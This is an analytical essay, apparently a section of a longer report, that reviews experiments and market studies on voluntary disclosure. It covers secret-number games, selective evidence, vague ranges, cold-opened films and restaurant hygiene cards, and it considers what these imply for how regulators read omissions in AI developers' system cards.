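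Markets may be better at interpreting silence than lone guessers. A buyer who overpays for an item and then learns what it is worth gets the kind of feedback that worked at Harvard. The auctions themselves may also explain part of these results. Jin and colleagues point out that bidders bring other biases to an auction, particularly one in which the winner pays their own bid, so prices reflect those biases as well as beliefs about silence. They designed the secret-number game to avoid this problem. A reader of a system card is seldom bidding against anyone, and may never learn the true quality of what the card left out.

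King and Wallin (1991) made the auction more realistic by allowing for sellers who did not know the asset's quality. Unravelling then failed more often, and the failures increased as the probability that the seller was informed fell. Rational receivers would also produce this pattern, so it is not evidence that receivers were naive.

### Talking it over, and a familiar setting

Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, adapted the game to test whether receivers did badly at Harvard because they were solving an abstract puzzle alone. Each sender faced two receivers for 30 rounds with fixed roles. In one version, the receivers could discuss their guesses in an online chat for up to a minute before each entered their own. In another, the researchers replaced the neutral language with a story in which the sender was a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a food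 hygiene rating and the receivers were customers.

Neither letting receivers consult each other nor presenting the game as a story about restaurant hygiene ratings made a significant difference to receivers' guesses or beliefs, compared with a plain version of the game. This is discouraging, because people who consult each other often do better on other reasoning tasks, and most adults know why a restaurant might not display its hygiene rating. The restaurant story led senders to expect harsher customers, but they still hid ratings about as often.

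Montero and Sheth also found that some of the silence came from senders' own mistakes. Given how receivers actually guessed, senders with middling numbers would have earned more by disclosing more often. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann had found something similar in 2015, when senders playing workers often failed to reveal their productivity even though the receiver was a computer that made no errors of inference. A developer's omission may likewise be a misjudgement from which the developer gains nothing.

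### When the reader would rather not know

Receivers in the secret-number game cared only about guessing the number correctly. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022) studied receivers who could also care what the number was. Participants took an IQ test online. In some treatments, the sender then had information about the receiver's rank on that test, while in others the rank was a meaningless number. Senders could state the rank exactly or give a range that contained it, so a vague message took the place of silence.

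The researchers also varied what the sender wanted. Some senders earned more if the receiver guessed a good rank, so a suspicious receiver should respond to a vague message with the least flattering guess, the worst rank in the range. Others earned more if the receiver guessed a poor rank, and the same reasoning should then lead the receiver to the most flattering guess, the best rank in the range.

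Across 2,000 games without feedback, receivers were significantly less sceptical when scepticism implied that they had done badly on the test than when the same reasoning concerned a meaningless rank. The worse the implied rank, the less often they drew the conclusion. A flattering conclusion did not make them more sceptical than a neutral one, perhaps because they were already reasoning as well as they could. Receivers managed to reason about their own intelligence when the answer was pleasant, so the difficulty of that reasoning does not explain why they did it less often when the answer was unpleasant.

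Hagenbach and Saucet also found that people who scored higher on the IQ test made better sceptical inferences in general, so ability matters as well as what the reader hopes to find. A system card doesn't affect its readers' self-esteem as an IQ score does, but a company that has already built its product on a model has reason to hope that a missing test result is harmless, and so does an official who has publicly praised the developer. These experiments cannot show whether such hopes reduce scepticism as much as people's hopes about their own IQ scores do.

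### Competition and uncertainty about the evidence

In *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025) compared markets with and without competition between sellers. Competing sellers disclosed more, as expected, since they have more reason to stand out. But buyers became more naive about what was still missing, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra disclosure.

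The reason seems to be the word "competition", or something close to it, since describing a situation as competitive instead of as a monopoly was enough to change how buyers behaved. Penczynski and colleagues compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people given safety equipment take more risks. Buyers in these experiments apparently felt that competition was protecting them and stopped protecting themselves, but their confidence was misplaced. AI developers also compete, so a reader might similarly conclude that any serious problem with a model would come out because rivals would advertise their own better results.

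The same three researchers, Koch, Penczynski and Zhang, got a more encouraging result in *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty* (2025), where they instead made buyers unsure how much verifiable information the seller had to choose from. Buyers adapted quite well and, if anything, became more sceptical, even though this uncertainty makes silence harder to interpret.

Both studies concern sellers who report selectively, which is a slightly different problem from complete silence. Together, they suggest that a person's scepticism can vary. Koch and colleagues think it depends on whether something in the situation prompts people to look closely. Uncertainty about the evidence may be such a prompt, because a buyer who wonders what evidence the seller might have is already thinking about what the seller has left out. A competitive label seems to make people look less closely.

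### A good reputation can make silence look better

Readers usually know something about a sender before they open its documents. *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) gave receivers a public signal that was correlated with the sender's private information. Although the signal gave them extra information, it could leave receivers worse informed.

A small extension of the earlier model, with quality again spread evenly from 0 to 1, shows how this can happen. Suppose the public signal equals the sender's true quality half of the time and is otherwise a random number, and that in this case the signal is 0.9. A naive receiver ignores the silence and estimates quality from the signal alone, at m = (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. Rational receivers still put a silent sender at half the threshold t, so with a share c of naive receivers

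t = c × m + (1 − c) × t/2

which gives t = 2cm/(1 + c). If c is 0.4, as at Harvard, a sender with no public signal (m = 0.5) hides anything below 0.29. With the signal of 0.9, the sender hides anything below 0.40. The average belief about a silent sender rises from 0.29 to 0.40, while the true average rises only from 0.14 to 0.20. With no naive receivers, unravelling would be complete whatever the signal.

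Chen and Jin found the same pattern in the laboratory. The more favourable the signal, the less senders disclosed, and receivers' guesses after silence rose towards the signal. The loss of information was greatest when the signal was moderately reliable, because it was strong enough to reassure receivers but too noisy to replace what senders had stopped telling them. A nearly worthless signal hardly moves anyone's guess, and a highly accurate one largely makes up for the missing disclosure.

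This complicates the case for letting excellent senders stay silent. In the countersignalling example, receivers were right to think well of a silent sender with a good reputation. When receivers are partly naive, a good reputation also protects senders who are hiding something. If a card leaves out a particular safety test, the developer's general standing or the model's place on a public leaderboard is probably a moderately reliable signal at best.

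### People who visibly refuse to answer

Some well-known experiments seem to contradict the idea that people give silence the benefit of the doubt. In *Hiding Personal Information Reveals the Worst* (2016), John, Barasz and Norton asked participants to judge people who had either answered unflattering personal questions, such as about drug use, or openly declined to. Participants often preferred those who admitted bad conduct to those who declined to answer, both as potential dates and as job candidates.

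An obvious explanation is that refusals in the laboratory are visible. When someone selects "choose not to answer", the refusal appears on the page. Most omissions in advertisements and official documents leave nothing to see, so many people probably don't notice them. Sah and Read (2020) studied marketers that withheld information about their products and found that consumers became more wary when prompts drew their attention to the gap.

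But visibility cannot be the whole explanation. Whenever a sender in the secret-number game stayed silent, the receiver saw a blank space where the message should have been and knew that the sender had chosen to leave it blank. Receivers still underestimated what the silence meant.

A better explanation is that the two kinds of experiment measured different things. Receivers at Harvard estimated a number that the computer had drawn at random. The number reflected nothing about the sender's character, and the rules allowed the sender to withhold it. John and colleagues asked whom people would trust, date or hire, and attributed the penalty for refusing to answer to a loss of trust. They found this penalty even when the hidden fact was flattering, such as giving blood. People can judge someone evasive for refusing to answer without forming any view about the hidden answer.

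The comparison with confession supports this. Even the most suspicious reader of a refusal can only assume that it hides the worst possible answer, which would put the refuser level with someone who admitted that answer. If people prefer the person who confessed, they must be penalising the refusal itself. In the New York sessions, receivers guessed lower when their guesses would lose a real sender money, which is faint evidence of the same impulse.

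The 2016 experiments also cannot show whether people's judgements were too harsh. Jin and colleagues could compare each guess with the number the sender had hidden. A judgement about trustworthiness has no such number to be checked against, so harshness alone does not show that people inferred correctly.

If this applies to AI documents, a marked redaction can lower a reader's trust in the developer without much changing the reader's estimate of the danger. An unmarked omission might change neither. A regulator assessing a model's risk should separate trust in the developer from the estimate of danger, because a developer could lose trust over a trivial redaction yet keep it after leaving out an important test without saying so.

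### From students to regulators

None of these experiments used regulators, and Jin and colleagues caution against applying the size of their effects to other settings. The results do not imply that a regulator would overestimate withheld results by half a point on a five-point scale of danger. The experiments are more useful for showing which mistakes people make even under good conditions. Unlike the reader of a 319-page system card, receivers in the laboratory knew the full range of possible numbers, knew that the sender had the information, and had nothing else to read.

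Regulators have advantages that the students in these experiments lacked. They know which tests a competent developer normally runs, so they can better judge whether the missing evidence is likely to exist. They can often ask the developer, which no receiver in the games could do. They also deal with the same few companies year after year, and developers know that a regulator who catches them hiding a bad result can remember it. Jin and colleagues took care to prevent such repeated dealings. Partners were anonymous, and in a session of 14 people the chance of meeting the same one twice in a row was under 8 percent.

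Repeated contact helps a regulator more if the regulator finds out what was missing. Participants without feedback played 45 rounds and remained too trusting. A regulator could read ten successive cards from one company and learn just as little if the omitted results never come to light. The incident statistics that California will send its legislators from 2027 are even less informative than the table that failed to help participants at Harvard, because that table included the numbers senders had withheld, while a summary of incident reports can count only reported incidents.

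When regulators do get feedback on an omission, it tends to follow a leak, a lawsuit or an accident, so they hear mainly about omissions that concealed something serious. They rarely learn that a developer left out a section because it seemed dull. In the laboratory, receivers saw every withheld number, whether high or low, and their guesses ended up close to the truth. An official who sees only the serious cases could become more suspicious than the evidence warrants. That error might persist, since receivers at Harvard who guessed too low did not correct themselves even when shown the right answer.

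## Laboratory experiments on partial, selected and complicated reports

In the secret-number game, a sender reported everything or nothing. The developer of a system card usually discloses hundreds of facts and omits others. It also chooses which tests to describe, whether to give an exact score or a range, and how easy the card is to read. Four laboratory studies each isolate one of these choices. As before, senders could not lie and wanted high guesses, while receivers wanted accurate ones. Most participants were students guessing about numbers or coloured urns, so applying the results to readers of AI documents is an extrapolation.

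### One number shown, another withheld

If a firm reports its sales in New York but not in Boston, investors can contrast the sales it reported with the omission. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) tested whether this kind of contrast makes people more suspicious.

The participants were 120 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Half played the secret-number game with one number from 1 to 5. The other half played with two numbers, drawn independently, and the sender could report both, one or neither. The receiver guessed each number separately and saw "No message" in place of any number the sender withheld. Participants kept the same role for 50 rounds and received no feedback.

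In theory, a second number should not increase disclosure. Full unravelling is possible with one number or two, but with two there is also an equilibrium in which senders hide a few of the lowest pairs, such as a 1 and a 2. In either two-number equilibrium, a sender who shows only one number must be hiding a 1.

| | One number | Two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 5.9% | 15.7% |
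| Senders who reported a 2 | 29.1% | 51.2% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 72.5% | 76.9% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| True average of withheld numbers | 1.79 | 1.87 |
| Average guess about withheld numbers | 2.25 | 2.58 |

For 1s and 2s together, disclosure doubled from 16.5 to 33.4 percent. The rates for higher numbers hardly changed.

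In the last 20 rounds, Farina and Leccese asked senders what they expected receivers to guess. Senders expected a guess of just under 2 after complete silence, whether they had one number or two. If they showed one number and hid the other, they expected a guess of 1.75 for the hidden one. They evidently thought receivers would judge a hidden number more harshly next to a reported 5 than after complete silence, so they disclosed more of their low numbers.

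Receivers guessed about 2.60 for a missing number when the other was reported and 2.56 when both were withheld, which was not how senders expected them to react. When only one number was withheld, its true average was 1.83. Farina and Leccese's tables show that receivers did mark withheld numbers down from 3, the average of all the numbers, but by too little, although the paper's introduction describes the guesses as close to 3. In the earlier model of naive receivers, c was about 0.4 with one number, as at Harvard, and about 0.6 with two.

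The receivers' stated beliefs show the same problem. They thought there was a substantial chance that the hidden number was higher than the one shown, although senders who showed only one number hid the higher one just 13 percent of the time. Farina and Leccese conclude that receivers considered the two numbers separately. As in the original game, the receiver probably has the harder task. A sender with a 5 and a 2 has to compare them when deciding what to show, while a receiver sees only the 5.

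Senders would have earned more by hiding more of their 2s, since receivers guessed well above 2, but without feedback they could not learn this. AI developers may likewise disclose some unwelcome results because they overestimate how suspicious readers would be of an omission. If so, disclosure could fall as developers learn how readers respond.

### Showing the best three of fifty

A receiver who gets "no message" can at least see that something is missing. But a card with space for three test results looks complete when it contains three, even if the developer ran many more tests. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compares these two problems in one experiment. It distinguishes concealment, which leaves a space for evidence empty, from selection, which fills the space with the most favourable evidence from a larger pool.

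Farina and colleagues build on Milgrom's model. A sender knows the truth and has N imperfect pieces of evidence about it, but can show the receiver at most K of them. Both sides know N and K. If K equals N, the sender can conceal evidence but cannot select it. If N is much larger than K, the sender can usually find K favorable pieces to show. In the equilibrium they focus on, senders show their K best pieces, although they may show fewer to avoid including evidence of the lowest grade.

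In the laboratory, the truth was the colour of an urn, red or yellow with equal probability. Each ball in the urn had a letter on it:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender saw the colour and the letters on N randomly drawn balls, then showed the receiver up to K of them. The receiver stated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned one point for each percentage point of that probability, so they always wanted the receiver to believe the urn was red.

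If the sender had only one ball and it was an A, the probability of a red urn is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82 percent. If the sender picked the A from ten balls, it means much less. A yellow urn produces at least one A in ten draws with probability 1 − 0.9^10, about 65 percent, and a red urn almost always does. The probability of a red urn is then only about 60 percent. The same calculation gives the correct belief after the best possible message in each version of the game, provided that senders always show their best balls:

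| Message | N = K | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A (K = 1) | 82% | 60% | 50% |
| Three As (K = 3) | 99% | 93% | 53% |

A larger pool also changes the meaning of a mediocre message. If the sender has only one ball, a B implies a 56 percent chance that the urn is red. If a B is the best of ten, the chance is below 1 percent, because ten balls from a red urn would almost certainly include an A. Farina and colleagues call this the revelation effect. It works against the imitation effect, in which a larger pool helps senders with a yellow urn look like senders with a red one. With three spaces, the revelation effect should make messages more informative as the pool grows from three balls to ten, but by fifty balls the imitation effect is stronger.

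Suppose a developer runs 50 safety tests and reports only the best three, all with excellent results. Suppose also that a safe model gets an excellent result on 45 percent of such tests and an unsafe one on 10 percent, and that a reader initially considers the two equally likely. If the developer had run only those three tests, the reader could be 99 percent sure that the model was safe. Because they are the best three of 50, the reader should be only 53 percent sure. The published scores are accurate in both cases, and the two cards could be identical. These percentages are invented, and real test results are seldom independent of one another, but readers of real cards also can't tell much from the reported scores without knowing how many tests the developer ran.

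### What senders showed and receivers believed

Farina and colleagues ran six treatments, with K at 1 or 3 and N at K, 10 or 50. The 414 participants, undergraduates at Columbia and New York University, played 30 rounds in fixed roles. After each round they saw the colour of the urn and all the balls the sender had. The results below come from the last 15 rounds, when participants had had time to learn. Farina and colleagues calculated the average grade by scoring an A as 4 and a D as 1, and counting a blank as a D. Balls shown at random would average 2.5.

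| | Spaces filled | Average grade shown | Receivers' overestimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, N = 1 | 66% | 2.31 | 6.6 |
| K = 1, N = 10 | 100% | 3.63 | 11.7 |
| K = 1, N = 50 | 100% | 3.61 | 10.0 |
| K = 3, N = 3 | 63% | 2.27 | 5.2 |
| K = 3, N = 10 | 95% | 3.24 | 5.3 |
| K = 3, N = 50 | 97% | 3.54 | 12.1 |

When senders had no choice of balls, they left about a third of the spaces empty. With 10 or 50 balls, they filled nearly every space, mostly with the best they had.

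Receivers understood that senders were selecting what to show, but they did not adjust for it enough. After a single A, they put the probability of a red urn at 82 percent on average when the sender had one ball and at 64 percent when the sender had fifty. With three spaces, increasing the pool from 3 balls to 50 lowered receivers' guesses by 28 points for messages of the same grade, but the guesses should have fallen by 43 given how senders actually behaved.

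Farina and colleagues compared the two kinds of error using completely empty messages in the treatments without selection and full messages in the treatments with it. Receivers overestimated by 9.9 points after an empty message when K was 1, and by 14.6 when K was 3. After selected evidence, they overestimated by 4.7 to 11.6 points. In all but one comparison, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Receivers did better when a message was full and the sender had no other balls to choose from, overestimating by 5 points with one ball and slightly underestimating with three.

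Selection did more damage overall because it was much more common. Most messages contained something even in the treatments where concealment was the only option, while nearly every message from a pool of fifty was selected.

Both errors could come from naive receivers who learn nothing from a blank and treat each displayed ball as if the computer had chosen it at random. Farina and colleagues show that a fixed share of such receivers, mixed with rational ones, would produce errors that vary across the treatments much as the observed errors did. If this is right, a person who infers too little from an omission will probably also be too impressed by hand-picked results.

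With three spaces and fifty balls, 71 percent of senders played roughly as the theory predicts, but another 17 percent showed their best balls only when the urn was red. When it was yellow, they held back good balls that would have misled the receiver. Farina and colleagues call these senders "deception averse". They earned less as a result, averaging 51 points per round compared with 65 for the selective senders.

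Because of these senders, messages contained more information than the theory predicts. In the same treatment, the correlation between the urn's colour and the best possible guess was 0.39, compared with a predicted 0.22. The correlation between the colour and receivers' actual guesses was only 0.15, so receivers did not use much of the information in the messages.

The experiment also suggests that requiring senders to show exactly K pieces of evidence does little when N is large, because senders already fill nearly all the spaces. If a regulator required three safety evaluations in every card, a developer with fifty could comply by publishing its best three. Farina and colleagues estimate in a simulation that, even with one ball and one space, the rule would raise the correlation between truth and guess from 0.32 to at most 0.34. The gain is small partly because deception-averse senders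 could no longer withhold a misleadingly good ball.

Extra space helped when the sender had ten balls but showed no sign of helping when the sender had fifty. With ten balls, raising K from 1 to 3 increased the correlation between truth and guess from 0.26 to 0.62. With fifty, the correlation went from 0.23 to 0.15, a change that could be due to chance. Three spaces are still very few for a sender with fifty balls.

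In this experiment, Farina and colleagues always told receivers the value of N, so that errors could not come from wrong guesses about the size of the pool. Readers of a system card seldom know how many tests the developer ran, so they have to estimate N before they can begin the calculation above. Koch, Penczynski and Zhang's results suggest that this uncertainty need not make readers more trusting.

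### Vague ranges

A sender can also choose words that are true but vague. A college ranked tenth will probably call itself a "top 10" college, which sounds better. Grossman's buyers would read "top 10" as tenth, just as they would read "at least six apples" as exactly six. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) tested how many people read statements this way.

In an experiment at a Munich laboratory, 158 people played 15 rounds of a game in which a sender could report on a secret number from 0 to 5. Under flexible language, the sender could state any range that included the number. Under precise language, the sender could only state the exact number or stay silent. Participants kept the same role throughout and saw the true number after every round.

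With flexible language, the sender's best strategy is to state a range from the true number up to 5. A sender with a 2 says "2 to 5". A sophisticated receiver guesses 2, because a sender with a higher number would have started the range higher. A naive receiver guesses the middle of the range, 3.5. In the last ten rounds, senders with a 2, 3 or 4 most often gave the range from their number up to 5, although those with a 1 still tended to say nothing.

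After a range or silence, receivers' guesses clustered at the bottom and in the middle of the possible range. On average, receivers guessed a quarter of the way up, while the true number was 13 percent of the way up. Deversi and colleagues classed receivers as naive if at least 15 percent of their guesses in such rounds were exactly in the middle. By this measure, 57 percent of receivers were sophisticated, and vague ranges misled the naive receivers most.

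Requiring precise language reduced disclosure from 75 to 51.5 percent of rounds. Under flexible language, a sender with a 2 can say "2 to 5" and raise naive receivers' guesses without lowering anyone else's below 2. Under precise language, receivers guess 2 if the same sender discloses. If the sender stays silent, naive receivers guess 2.5 and sophisticated ones guess less than 2, so silence is better for the sender if enough receivers are naive. Under precise language, senders with a 0 or a 1 almost never disclosed, those with a 2 disclosed 40 percent of the time, and those with higher numbers disclosed more than 80 percent of the time.

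Precision reduced naive receivers' errors by about a quarter of a point on average. Silence still misled them, but fewer senders could take advantage of it. Theory predicts that precision will increase the errors of sophisticated receivers, who can decode "2 to 5" but cannot tell whether a silent sender has a 0, a 1 or a 2. Their errors rose by 0.14, but this could be chance.

It is less clear that precise language helped receivers as a whole. Across all rounds, the average error fell by only 0.06, which could easily be due to chance. In the 70 percent of rounds in which senders played as the theory predicts, it fell by 0.16, which was statistically significant, but Deversi and colleagues acknowledge that they formed this hypothesis afterwards. The overall reduction was small in large part because of 12 rounds in which a sender with a 5 stayed silent for no apparent reason, 11 of them under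 precise language. Companies would probably make this mistake less often than students do, which is a reason to take the restricted result seriously, but the evidence for a general benefit is still weaker than the evidence for naive receivers.

Senders and receivers also learned over the rounds. Under flexible language, receivers placed the number 32 percent of the way up the range in the first five rounds and 19 percent in the last five. Under precise language, receivers became more sceptical of silence, and the share of senders with a 2 who disclosed it rose from 21 to 67 percent. A ban on vague statements might therefore cause much silence at first, and less later if readers ever learn what was withheld.

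### Accurate reports that are hard to read

A sender who has to disclose everything exactly can still make the report hard to understand. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) studied this by removing the option of silence from the secret-number game. Each sender had to report their true number, from 1 to 10, but could choose to present it as a sum of up to 20 positive and negative integers generated by the computer. The receiver then had 60 seconds to guess the total.

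The unravelling argument applies here too. If receivers assume that a long sum hides a low number, every sender except those with a 1 should keep the report simple.

In the main sessions, 294 people played 30 rounds at Harvard, switching roles at random and seeing the true number after each round. Senders used more than five numbers over half the time. When the true number was 1 or 2, more than 72 percent of senders used at least 15 numbers, and a majority used the maximum of 20. When it was 9 or 10, more than 72 percent used five or fewer, and a majority reported the number on its own.

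Complex reports helped senders with low and middling totals. When a report contained at least 15 numbers, the true total averaged 3.71 and receivers' guesses averaged 4.22. Arithmetic mistakes alone do not explain the overestimates, because people erred about equally in both directions on a test with no sender. Receivers should also have corrected for the possibility of a mistake. Someone who hurriedly adds 20 numbers and gets 7 should suspect an error, since senders with a total of 7 usually kept their reports short.

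Receivers knew that long reports were bad news. When Jin and colleagues asked them afterwards what number typically lay behind a report of 16 to 20 numbers, they said 2.5 on average, which was below the true figure of 3.6. But when they had such a report in front of them, they guessed 4.2, which was too high.

Jin and colleagues at first attributed this to overconfidence. They gave 160 participants a test with four sums of 20 numbers each. About 34 percent got all four right, while 42 percent thought they had. People who overestimate their ability to add will give too little weight to the sender's choice of a long report. In a 2021 revision, however, they also reported that 12.6 percent of participants seemed naive about why senders used complexity. This minority was not visible in the average answer of 2.5. When *Complex Disclosure* appeared in a journal in 2022, its abstract listed naivety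 and overconfidence as possible causes without choosing between them.

The experiment suggests that readers can know that companies hide bad news in long documents and still trust their own reading of a long system card too much. It does not show that a long card is hiding something. In the game, complexity served only to confuse, whereas a developer that runs many tests needs many pages to describe them. Cutting a card to three pages would also bring back the problem of selective reporting.

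### Comparing the errors

| Study | What the sender controlled | Average overestimate | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farina and Leccese | Which of two numbers to show | 0.7 on a scale from 1 to 5 | None |
| Farina and colleagues | Which 3 of 50 balls to show | 12 points out of 100 | Every round |
| Deversi and colleagues | How wide a range to state | 12% of the possible range | Every round |
| Jin and colleagues | How long a sum to use | 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 10 | Every round |

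The scales and the feedback differ too much for these figures to rank the errors by size, but the designs do separate their causes.

In every study except the one on long sums, senders could leave information out, and receivers misinterpreted the gaps in the same way as people did at Harvard. Receivers could always tell that something was missing, but they failed to think through why. Readers of a system card can make the same mistake, and they can also fail to notice that anything is missing, which was not possible in these experiments.

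With fifty balls or a vague range, the receiver sees no gap to question. Receivers go wrong by treating evidence as typical when the sender chose it for being favourable, or by treating every number in a range as equally likely when the sender chose where the range began. They need to know what else the sender could have shown or said, so pointing out gaps would not help them.

Receivers misread only the long sums. Their arithmetic errors were random, but receivers tended to guess too high because they did not allow for the sender's reasons for making the sum long. A better calculator would have solved this in the laboratory. The equivalent for a system card would be an expert reader or a good summary, but a developer that writes the summary also chooses what to include.

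Feedback nearly eliminated the errors about silence in the original secret-number game, but it worked less well here. Receivers still overestimated in the later rounds of all three experiments that provided feedback, and in the experiment with long sums their errors were about as large with feedback as without. In the original game, silent senders nearly always had a low number, so receivers could easily learn what silence meant. Learning from feedback is harder when the evidence is selected. If senders always show their best three of fifty balls, three As come from a red urn slightly more than half of the time, so a receiver who believes them will often turn out to be right. Similarly, a regulator who relies on hand-picked test results could approve several models that cause no trouble and conclude that the results were good evidence.

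## Evidence from consumer markets

Unlike laboratory experimenters, who know what the sender hid, researchers studying markets can judge how buyers interpret an omission only if the missing information becomes available some other way. To study sellers who withheld information, economists have used reviews published after a film opened, labels that a new law required on bottles, and county records of inspection scores that restaurants chose not to display. The buyers were cinema audiences, shoppers, diners and students, so the findings apply to readers of AI documents only by analogy.

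### Films withheld from critics

A studio normally shows a film to critics well before its release. Sometimes it skips these screenings, a practice called a "cold opening", and the first reviews appear only after the public has started buying tickets. Audiences who reasoned like Milgrom's buyer would assume that such a film was dreadful, so the studio would gain nothing by withholding it from critics.

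*To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) checked this against 1,303 films that opened widely in the United States. Studios withhold their worse and cheaper films from critics, and these earned $38 million less on average than the rest, so a raw comparison can't separate the effect of missing reviews from that of low quality. To measure quality, the researchers used Metacritic's average score, which was available even for withheld films by the Monday after they opened, once critics had reviewed them. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) describes how they then compared withheld films with screened films of the same score, holding constant the fans' ratings, budget, advertising, number of cinemas, stars, genre and competition. If audiences guess the quality of withheld films correctly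 on average, the two groups should earn about the same.

The withheld films earned 10 to 30 percent more at the US box office, according to the 2012 paper, and the 2013 paper shows that most of the difference came late in the decade.

| | 2000–2005 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Films compared | 778 | 525 |
| Share withheld from critics | 6% | 18% |
| Extra opening-weekend revenue from withholding | 6% (could be chance) | 35% |
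| Average quality of withheld films (percentile) | 13 | 24 |
| Quality that audiences seem to have expected (percentile) | 25 | 50 |

The last row comes from a model in which people reason only a few steps ahead, and it is less reliable than the others. The figure of 25 is very imprecise, and the 50 means that the model fits the later years best if audiences concluded nothing from the missing reviews. Still, the rival model, in which audiences assume the worst, predicts that withheld films will earn 7 to 10 percent less than screened ones, when they actually earned more.

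Brown and colleagues also matched each withheld film with screened films that had looked equally likely to be withheld. This raised the estimated gain for the whole decade to 35 to 55 percent, but they again found no reliable gain before 2006.

Two other patterns suggest that audiences expected too much of withheld films. Fans rated these films about half a point lower, out of ten, than screened films of comparable quality. The extra revenue was also smaller abroad, especially in Mexico, where films tended to open after the American reviews were out. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, which covered 856 films, found a 15 percent revenue gain at home and none in foreign markets or DVD sales.

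A misleadingly good trailer could produce much the same pattern. It would sell tickets but disappoint fans, and the studio would have reason to withhold the film from critics. Brown and colleagues reasoned that, if this were the explanation, studios would spend heavily on marketing these films and profit from it, but withheld films with unusually large marketing budgets did worse. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a good trailer need not be expensive. Brown and colleagues also warn against attributing the extra revenue entirely to withholding.

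### Salad dressing before and after compulsory labels

Before the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, American food companies could choose whether to print nutrition facts on most products. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) uses label information and supermarket scanner data to compare salad dressings before and after the law made labels compulsory. When labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings did not. This pattern fits the start of unravelling, but the process was incomplete, because the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat. After these dressings had to carry labels, sales of the fattiest ones fell significantly.

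Sales of the fattest salad dressings could fall after labels appear whether or not shoppers had been too trusting of unlabelled bottles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three unlabelled dressings contain 6, 10 and 14 grams of fat per serving, and shoppers assume 10 grams for each, which is right on average. When the labels appear, the 14-gram dressing loses customers and the 6-gram one gains them, although shoppers had not underestimated the fat in unlabelled dressings as a group. If they had assumed only 7 grams, sales of the three together should fall.

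The study does establish that voluntary labelling left shoppers without information they would have used. Similarly, a reader who correctly suspects every AI developer that omits a test result still cannot tell the mildly bad results from the terrible ones.

In *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?*, Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff are more optimistic about voluntary labelling. They argue that competition pushes manufacturers to advertise whatever is attractive about their products. They also suggest that a mandate may at first change what companies make more than what people buy. Hygiene grades in Los Angeles give some support to this.

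### Hygiene cards in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county's inspectors began issuing grade cards, with an A for a score of at least 90, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. Some cities in the county immediately required restaurants to display the card in the window, while others left the choice to the owner for months.

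Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, linked inspection records to quarterly revenue from sales-tax data for 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Where display became compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7 percent for restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent for those with a B, and fell by 1 percent for those with a C. Where display was optional, revenue rose by 3.3 percent for A restaurants, and B and C restaurants did not do detectably worse. Diners there apparently did not penalize restaurants for not showing a grade.

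Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage was the reason. It had stressed that the cards were compulsory without explaining that in many cities they were optional. A diner who saw no card in the window would therefore assume that the restaurant had not yet been inspected, and a restaurant with a B could pass for one still waiting. In terms of the missing-evidence model, diners underestimated how likely the restaurant was to have a grade, so even a diner who reasoned perfectly from that false belief would still have eaten there.

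This is a conjecture about what diners thought, based on revenue and press reports. If it is right, diners needed to be told only one fact about the rules, which is much simpler than teaching people to reason about omissions. A similar fact about the rules might help a reader who wrongly assumes that an AI developer never ran a test.

The cards also changed sellers' behaviour. Compulsory display raised the average inspection score by 4.4 points, and optional display raised it by 3.25. The small gap could mean that voluntary disclosure works nearly as well as a mandate, or that owners in the optional cities expected display to become compulsory soon. Jin and Leslie do not treat the result as strong evidence for or against unravelling.

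Some of the rise in restaurant inspection scores after the grade cards came in probably did not reflect cleaner kitchens. Scores clustered at exactly 90, the lowest A, most likely because inspectors sometimes overlooked a violation to spare a restaurant a B. Jin and Leslie argue that kitchens also got cleaner, citing a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness when restaurants had to display the cards. Ho and colleagues disputed that estimate in 2019.

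### Good sellers who keep quiet

Maricopa County in Arizona adopted voluntary grade cards for restaurants in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58 percent of subsequent inspections led to a grade being posted online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post, as theory predicts. Among those with an A, however, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones, so diners who assumed the worst about every missing grade would have avoided some of the county's cleanest kitchens. After considering other explanations, the paper attributes this pattern to a mixture of ordinary signalling and countersignalling.

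American business schools show the pattern even more clearly. For *Strategic Disclosure*, Luca and Smith (2014) checked the main web pages of 240 schools in the spring of 2012 for any mention of a ranking. They also looked for accreditation by the AACSB, which accredits about 5 percent of the world's business schools, including nearly all of those in the sample.

| Rank in *U.S. News* | Mention any ranking | Mention AACSB accreditation |
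|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 9% | 0% |
| 11–25 | 40% | 7% |
| 26–50 | 88% | 21% |
| 51–75 | 76% | 35% |
| 76–116 | 67% | 64% |
| Unranked | 66% | 78% |

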